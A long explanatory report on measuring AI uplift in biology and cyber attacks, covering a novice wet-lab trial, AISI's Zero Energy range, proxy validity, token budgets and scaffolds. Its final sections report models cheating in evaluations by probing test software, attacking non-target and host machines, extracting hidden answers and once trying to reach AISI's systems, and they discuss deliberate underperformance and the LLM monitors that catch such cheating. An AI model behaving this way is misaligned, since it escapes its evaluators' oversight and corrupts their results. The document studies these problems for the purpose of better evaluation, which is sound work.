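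The trial's planning estimates were wrong mainly for the second and third core tasks. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, which was almost exactly right. They also expected 59% to pass the second task and 42% to pass the third, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence.

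Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the sequence. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

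The success rates on the separate tasks would not have predicted the completion rates either. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt the third task, so anyone who passed the second and third tasks had completed the sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, multiplying their success rates would give completion rates of about 2.8% for people with models and 2.2% for people without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, which suggests that the same people tended to pass both tasks. Multiplying would therefore have predicted too few completions in both groups, and a small advantage for people with models that did not appear.

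Hong and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned in advance. It pools all five tasks, so that the estimate for each one draws on the others, and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the statistical model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a probability of about 86% that language models help at all.

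For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people finished with models than without them. The estimate is higher than the raw result because it also uses results from the separate tasks, most of which favoured models. This is reasonable if models help about equally across tasks, but the estimate is not independent evidence that models helped anyone complete the sequence.

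### Why good scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations, and both could be true. The first is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to a novice, because experts write the questions in technical language. Unlike an expert, a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

The computer-based study complicates this explanation, because novices with models did very well on expert-written virology questions. Technical wording alone did not stop them from benefiting from the models. But a benchmark gives the novice a well-defined question to pass on to the model. In a laboratory, a novice whose cells are dying first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out which details matter and describe them, and the benchmark doesn't test whether they can.

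The other explanation is underelicitation. Participants had four hours of general training in using language models, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. The result may therefore underestimate what people could do with the same models after more practice, or with tools that other developers build around them.

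The trial's data only weakly support this explanation. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But the estimate is imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because the models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examined participants' conversations and notebooks from the second core task and found that the models often gave bad advice. Before starting the bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The work came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also helped write the computer-based study.

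The success rate at the bench for this task may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original trial's count implied. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people succeeded, or 21% of the 56, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, including the 12 who did.

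The original step score was too lenient, which made the next step look harder than it was. The new figures also weaken the case that only a physical trial could have revealed the problem. A computer-based task on the same choice, with questions in the novices' own words, might have exposed the models' mistakes much more cheaply. The existing benchmarks may have predicted the trial's results poorly partly because they tested other things.

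These counts cover only people with models, so they don't show whether the internet group made the same mistakes less often. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested materials sooner, but that the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. That suggests the models' advice on materials was about as reliable as what people found for themselves.

The remaining failures may reflect a lack of tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this barrier is weaker than many people assume. They say a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while learning to diagnose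 unfamiliar failures takes years. They point out that many students, including some in high school, learn basic laboratory skills.

The cell culture results partly support them, since 55% of the internet group succeeded within eight weeks without a teacher, though students usually learn with supervision. Far fewer people succeeded at the second and third tasks. In the second, many of the failures in the group with models came from wrong choices made at a computer. There is no similar breakdown for the third, so poor technique could still be the main obstacle there.

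### Would newer models change the result?

Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The older models were also much less reliable when a question was badly worded, which matters for novices. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people would have passed the second task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better at the bench work. The effect on completing the whole sequence is more limited, because only 14 people with models passed the third task. Even if everyone had passed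 the second task, no more than 18% could have completed the sequence. To raise completion above that, better advice would also have to help with the third task or save enough time for more people to finish it.

Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change after seeing the 2025 results. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would complete the sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the analysis of the conversations appeared, and many forecasts of AI progress over this period have been too low.

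Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The newer evidence comes from tests of models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI designed it to include the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that benchmarks based on published figures may miss. These tasks are closer to laboratory work, but the model receives the data directly instead of relying on a novice to choose and describe it.

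OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 also includes a longer test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, with harmless organisms as the subject, GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. A good result would suggest that the model can plan and connect laboratory steps, which the 2025 trial did not require of its participants. It would not show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a real laboratory.

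## What does success against a harmless stand-in show?

Success against a harmless stand-in shows that a model, or a person using one, can do what the stand-in required. Whether they could also cause the real harm depends on how the stand-in differs from the real task. Nearly every end-to-end run raises this problem, because assessors can't let anyone rob a real company or grow a dangerous virus. Cyber tests come closest to being exceptions, because a firm can attack real software on its own machines. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a widely deployed database system and in mobile devices. But these tests still stop before anyone uses the flaws against a victim.

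A run can differ from the real harm in four ways:

- **Endpoint:** the result that counts as success may be easier or harder to reach than the harm.
- **Environment:** the network or laboratory may be smaller, tidier or better equipped than a real one.
- **Opposition:** less may stand in the actor's way. Opposition includes security software, the people who watch for intruders, suppliers who check their customers, and the police.
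- **Starting position:** the actor may begin with more or less access, information, equipment or help than a real one would have.

### A network with no planted way in

The most informative example is Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI published results from it on 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design.

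AISI built a weak route into its earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, for models to find, but did not build one into Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says Zero Energy tests whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own. Success is more impressive without a planted route, but failure is harder to interpret, because there may have been nothing to find until one model succeeds and shows that a route exists.

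Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the range as a network with three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that guards individual machines. The models started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login credentials. They had to retrieve the encoded password of the research network's main administrator account, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond that goal.

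GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median run for GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model needed little more than a third of the time and money.

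The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Other coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's news-site article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

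Both Astra models did what AISI calls original security research. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in 12 runs make it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is below about 78%. But every run used the same network, and if that network has an unusual weakness, all 12 runs could have benefited from it. Repeated runs on one network are therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

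### What the caveats do to the result

AISI published a long list of caveats, which the table sorts by how the range differs from a real attack. "Overstates" means the result makes the models look more capable than they would be against a similar, well-defended company.

| Difference from a real attack | Way | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was a single administrator password | Endpoint | Mostly overstates |
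| Small network with no real users or neglected old systems | Environment | Could do either |
| No cloud services | Environment | Unclear |
| No security team and no response to incidents | Opposition | Overstates |
| Some Windows protections off, and no patches from September 2026 or later | Opposition | Overstates |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Opposition | Overstates what a public user could do, but not the models' ability |
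| Misconfiguration that gave access to internal services | Starting position | Overstates |
| No internet access | Starting position | Understates |
| No human help, and limited budget and tools | Starting position | Understates |

The narrow goal probably matters less than it seems, because an attacker who controls the research network could read the research and might need little more skill to take it. A thief who wants only a few files might not need the administrator's password, which would make the test harder than the theft. But some attackers want to stay in a network for months or damage it, and Thesis9 notes that the test does not show whether a model could keep its access, avoid detection or cause real damage.

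A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in, but also less to search. Liu and colleagues found that AI systems wasted many steps on irrelevant machines, so a larger network might slow the systems down. But real companies also have employees whom an attacker can deceive and old systems that nobody maintains, which could make them easier to attack. AISI's range leaves out cloud services, which AISI says most organisations rely on for managing identities and for security. This makes the range unusual, but the effect on its overall difficulty is harder to judge.

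The missing security team is probably the most important caveat. Fifteen hours of experiments on a company's servers would give a team many chances to notice the attack. The NCSC also expects such attacks would likely be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a report on an IT news site. But detection only helps if somebody responds in time, and an attack of this length could fit into a weekend.

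AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login credentials, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. Attackers often move through a network using credentials they find there, so turning off that protection may have removed a real obstacle. The older patches matter less, since many real organisations are also behind on patching.

AISI switched off the safeguards to measure what the models can do, so their absence doesn't inflate the result as a measure of capability. But most people who want to misuse GPT-6.2 Astra would face safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests than the version AISI tested, and that it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

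The misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says the models effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the Harrow Freight example, this would be like starting the model inside the network, so the run would test the later stages of the intrusion much better than the entry.

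Accidental access let the models skip the first barrier, which makes the result weaker evidence for OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold by planning and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, or by developing zero-day exploits, so the rating doesn't depend on Zero Energy alone. AISI considers that the results support the Critical rating. They do support the parts about novelty and working from a broad goal, but it is more doubtful that the attacks were "end-to-end". In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test one starting point outside the network and one with a foothold, which would show how much the accidental access helped.

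AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' ability on this range, since a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve the results. But the models could do worse against a company with a security team, because they would face stronger opposition than they did on the range.

The comparison between the models is better supported than any claim about real companies. All three models attacked the same range, so the range's weaknesses alone cannot explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol did not. AISI adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

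### What a benign organism leaves out

In biology, the usual stand-in is a benign organism or a harmless version of a laboratory workflow. It preserves much of the manual difficulty, because people still have to keep living material healthy and free of contamination, wait days for results, notice when something has gone wrong and start again. If they have to use their own product from each step in the next one, early mistakes also spoil later work, as they would in the real workflow. The 2025 trial of novices did not test this, because staff supplied the materials for each task.

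A success overstates what a participant could do in reality because the test removes other barriers. A healthy culture of a harmless organism shows that someone can grow that organism, but not that they could produce a dangerous one or harm anyone with it. The participants work in an equipped laboratory, whereas a real actor might have to set one up. Nobody is trying to stop them, and they don't have to get past suppliers' checks or hide their work. Common harmless organisms also tend to have well-tested public instructions.

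Some differences can make success harder in the study than in a real attempt. Participants are often beginners with a fixed schedule, while a real group might include a trained biologist and take as long as it needs. A harmless organism can also be harder to grow than a dangerous one, because difficulty of growth has no fixed relation to danger.

### Why a good stand-in must do more than correlate

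Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. It can take years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that changes sooner. A surrogate chosen only because it predicts the outcome can be badly misleading.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but they also affected the heart in other ways that killed people.

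A surrogate therefore has to carry the effect of the treatment on the real outcome. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice expressed this as a condition. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the real outcome. Then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The test is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this test because, among patients with equally regular heartbeats, those taking the drugs were more likely to die.

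For a dangerous capability, the treatment is access to the model, the surrogate is success against the stand-in, and the outcome is success in causing the harm. In the invented trial, 15 of 50 novices with a model and 5 of 50 without one retrieved the planted file from Harrow's network. Suppose the real network also has a security team. The five who succeeded without the model are skilled, and three of them would get past the team. The 15 who succeeded with the model relied on advice that doesn't cover security teams, and only three of them would get past the team.

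In the real attack, then, three people in each group would succeed, and the uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to zero. Retrieving the file would still correlate with success, because nobody who failed to retrieve it could have succeeded. If the model helped just as much with the security team, so that nine of the 15 got past it, the real success rates would be 18% and 6%. The model would then triple a novice's chances in the real attack, as it did in the stand-in.

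The same reasoning applies when the "treatment" is a newer model. Sol succeeded in none of its runs on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the runs it completed. But the two models had almost the same average score on Irregular's single tasks in evasion, a skill that matters much more when a security team is watching. Success against well-monitored companies may therefore have risen much less than success on the range.

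### Checking stand-ins by their similarity to the harm

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a systematic way to decide which stand-ins to trust. They call the stand-in a proxy task and the harmful activity the target task. They measure uplift as the performance of people with a model divided by that of people without one. Their example scheme describes each task with 18 numbers, which cover the thinking, knowledge and resources it requires and the risks it poses. A formula then converts two tasks' numbers into a similarity score.

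Researchers could find out how much similarity is enough by collecting many pairs of proxy and target tasks, measuring uplift on both tasks in each pair, and checking whether the two uplifts are correlated. Correlating uplifts is better than correlating raw scores. Medical statisticians do something comparable when they check across many trials whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Comparing uplifts would reveal the problem in the Harrow example, where the uplift was large in the simulation and absent in the real attack.

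But this would require measuring the uplift in the real attack, which nobody can do for the worst harms. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first showing that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks before extending the finding to less similar ones. If all the tasks in that first stage are safe, the final step to a harmful one still depends on assuming that the 18 numbers capture everything that matters.

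Their worked example shows how this could fail. The proxy task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to write a plan for acquiring biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features for thinking, knowledge and resources, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four risk features, which include how easily others could detect the activity. The overall similarity is still 0.78 because the score combines all the features. The target task is also a stand-in for the harm, since it produces only a written plan.

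A second formula converts the similarity of 0.78 into an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues chose its parameters for illustration, and with those parameters even a similarity of zero would give a 68% chance. The similarity formula is also flawed, because doubling all the feature weights would halve the score. Vaccaro and colleagues present the scheme as an example that needs testing and refinement, and both faults look fixable.

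The standard for a valid proxy is also low and inconsistent. The threshold suggested in the main text is that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Even a high correlation would not show how large the real uplift is. If a model's uplift on the target were always a tenth of its uplift on the proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but using the proxy result as an estimate of the real uplift would overstate it tenfold.

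A more practical check would remove one difference between the stand-in and the real target at a time. AISI could add a security team to Zero Energy, run the same models again and see how many still succeed. This would provide evidence about real defended networks without attacking one. The two starting points planned for the next version would test the effect of the misconfiguration in the same way. Biologists could have participants carry their own materials from step to step, and measure how much that lowers the completion rate.

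### When the stand-in is harder than the real target

A stand-in can also be harder than the real harm, although most of the caveats so far suggest that it is easier. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices that real companies neglect. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. The NCSC also warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

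Events in 2026 support the view that many real targets are easier. During security evaluations that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These intrusions apparently did not require the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

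Whether the range is too hard or too easy depends on whom the attacker wants to harm. A criminal who will take any victim can look for the weakest of thousands of companies, and Zero Energy is much harder to attack than those. Sol failed there but might still be useful to such a criminal. An attacker who wants the secrets of one well-monitored company faces a security team, which the range left out. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened targets, so the second case is the relevant one for deciding whether a model meets it, and the range may well be too easy for that purpose.

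The argument is weaker in biology because someone trying to produce a dangerous organism can't avoid the laboratory work by choosing an easier victim. A stand-in could still be too hard for other reasons. The 2025 trial required beginners to work without a teacher and finish in eight weeks, so its low completion rate is poor evidence about what a trained group could do.

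## When does the result of an end-to-end run mislead?

The result of an end-to-end run can mislead even when the stand-in is well chosen. A capable model may fail because the test set-up limited it (a false failure), and a weaker model may reach the endpoint by a shortcut that reveals little about its ability to carry out the attack (a false success). Assessors also tend to do few runs, so luck can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

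### Why a weak set-up does more damage in a long run

A set-up fault usually affects only one task in a component battery, but it can ruin the rest of an end-to-end run. If the scaffold loses a password that the model found in Harrow Freight's network, the model may fail every later stage that needs it.

Suppose a fault spoils 2% of steps at random. It would lower the average component score by at most about two percentage points. But only 52% of 32-step attacks would have no spoiled steps, so if the model could not recover from a spoiled step, the completion rate would fall by almost half.

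Long runs can also fail for reasons that rarely affect short tasks. Once the model's context window is full, the scaffold has to summarise or discard earlier material, which may include something the model still needs. The token budget can also run out when the model is a few steps from the endpoint. That attempt counts as a failure, just like one in which the model could not work out how to proceed.

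### How much the token budget matters

AISI and Irregular tested how far larger budgets would raise success rates on their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the results for models released in November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model's working loop. Both used compaction to keep long runs going.

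Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, those tasks would have looked too hard for every model.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On a steady logarithmic curve, that would be about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

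Single runs were still fairly cheap; the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

These figures come from component tasks, and a tight budget lowers measured success more on whole attacks. AISI's later summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, even for Mythos Preview.

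AISI also compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot.

A single token limit for all tests cuts off the longest ones first. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks so that it can compare models. If an assessor used the same limit for a cyber range, models could pass the component tasks but fail the whole attack only because the attack needs more tokens.

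### Where extra tokens do not help

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended this work beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they told it only that its answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting answers in both conditions, and a task counted as solved if any answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when they increased the usual budget.

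| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
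| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The token budget can still matter in software engineering, despite the small gains there. The usual budgets for those two benchmarks are already large, and AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

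HealthBench is the clearest case in which more tokens did not help, since a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that more tokens help when a model can check its progress, for example by running code or trying an exploit. A model usually finds out at once whether a step in a cyberattack has worked, but a laboratory result may take days. The large gains in cyber tests are therefore weak evidence about the effect of larger budgets in biology. None of these benchmarks involved laboratory work.

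METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's budget on software tasks, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, barely changed the model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

An assessor can check whether a token budget was large enough by plotting success against tokens and seeing whether the curve is still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues did this for ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

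The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its skill. Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the 32 steps. A curve that flattens at a low level is much better evidence of inability than a low score at one budget. But a limit on time or turns can also flatten a curve, so the assessor has to check what stopped the runs.

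### One long run or several short ones?

An assessor with a fixed number of tokens can use them on one run or divide them among several. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared these options for four AI systems, with totals from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving with more tokens, though eventually more slowly, and past a certain point starting new attempts brought larger gains than extending one.

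McFadyen and colleagues found that whether ten short attempts work better than one long attempt with the same total budget depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, models solved 61% of questions at least once in ten short attempts and 42% in one long attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 70% and 67%, and the short attempts did better only when the total budget was near its maximum of 30 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts.

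A model needs a long run to complete a whole attack. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If an assessor divided 100 million tokens into ten attempts at it, each attempt would have only 10 million. Ten failures would look like stronger evidence than one, but the small token budget would have caused all of them.

Irregular proposes choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high with a very small budget because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that, on its coding tasks, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

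The lowest point on this curve is the most economical budget for an attacker, and AISI suggests that assessors use it to get good estimates without overspending. That budget is reasonable for estimating how attractive an attack would be to an ordinary criminal, but it is too low for ruling a model out, because a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay far more than the minimum for one valuable target.

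### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold can matter much more in a long attack than on component tasks. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), AI systems and ten human professionals looked for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, while staff watched for problems. Each weakness earned points for how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

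GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, a scaffold that Lin and colleagues built for long security work, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex, and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. On a set of capture-the-flag tasks, however, GPT-5 succeeded 48.6% of the time in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Anyone comparing the two scaffolds only on component tasks would have seen no reason to prefer ARTEMIS.

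The main reason seems to be persistence. GPT-5 declared that it had finished after less than 20 minutes in Codex and just under two hours in CyAgent. ARTEMIS divides the work into sessions and keeps notes between them, so it could continue for the full ten hours that counted. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues report only one result for each combination of model and scaffold. The results were also closer in valid findings than in scores, with about six findings for ARTEMIS and four for each of the others.

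Specialised scaffolds do not always help. METR found no significant difference between its own general scaffolds and two commercial ones, Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5. It points out that the commercial scaffolds are designed for work with a human user, who can correct the model along the way. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

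Assessors also cannot assume that more capable models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that they would, but his experiment on general tasks such as web research and file reading contradicted this. On the harder tasks, the largest gap between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model he tested. Part of the gap may be due to tools, since his simplest scaffold had a different set from the others.

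The scaffold also affects how many tokens a model needs to solve a task. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), changing the scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but success rates by no more than eight percentage points. A token limit that is more than sufficient in one scaffold may therefore end a run in another before the model finishes. If an assessor tests two models in different scaffolds with the same token limit, the comparison may be less fair than it looks.

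The consultancy Booz Allen makes the most dramatic claim about scaffolds. Its 2026 report, *The Offensive Frontier*, ranks 18 models by their ability to find software flaws and break into a defended network. Each model issued commands without an extra scaffold. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack scaffold and says the model "rivaled" Mythos.

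The direction of this result agrees with the research, but its size is hard to judge. Booz Allen does not give a score for the combined system or say how many times it ran. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says software closed a 67-point gap, which assumes that the Sonnet model fully matched Mythos on the same scale. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen released the ranking alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. The safer conclusion is that the ranking underestimates what many of the models could do, because Booz Allen deliberately left out the software a real attacker would use.

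### Refusals, deliberate failure and broken tests

A model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at capture-the-flag tasks. One model refused in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several gave up easily on difficult tasks, where about 30% of their messages said in effect that the task was impossible with the information provided.

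The longer an attack is, the more likely a refusal becomes at some point, just as a failed step does. If a model had an independent 10% chance of refusing at each of ten stages, about 65% of runs would include a refusal. The scaffold can also affect whether a model refuses. In the university test, Claude Code and another scaffold, MAPTA, produced no findings because the models refused the task, but the same models did not refuse in ARTEMIS.

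A model might also fail on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions on its release. More tokens and a better scaffold would not then reveal its full ability. To fail only in tests, the model would have to recognise that it was being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, but did not report that it underperformed deliberately.

Sometimes the test itself is at fault. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* study, two scaffolds used a different version of a program than the scoring software did, and 13 attempts failed when the scoring software crashed. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Such faults are easier to detect in a component battery, because every model unexpectedly fails the same task. On a range with one long attack, a broken machine at step 12 could be mistaken for a hard step.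 An assessor can check for faults before testing a model by having a person or a script follow the intended route from start to finish.

### When a success comes from a shortcut

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for answers, and attacked machines that were not targets, including the ones they were running on. The rate of cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

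AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of each run. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had identified, but the monitor may still miss cases, so the true rates of cheating are probably higher than the reported ones.

One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. A faulty test can therefore lead to a false success as well as a false failure, because a model that finds no legitimate route may try an illegitimate one. Some shortcuts also involve people outside the test, as when an agent in an AISI test proposed a malicious change to a public software project.

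Assessors can find it hard to decide which unexpected routes should count. A real attacker has no rules to follow, so a model that gets into Harrow's network through a printer the assessor forgot about has shown a relevant skill. If the model instead reads the planted file by breaking into the software that runs the simulation, it has also shown a skill, perhaps an alarming one. But Harrow's real network has no such software around it, so this success is weak evidence of whether the model could rob the company.

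The treatment of cheating can change a result enormously. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
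| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

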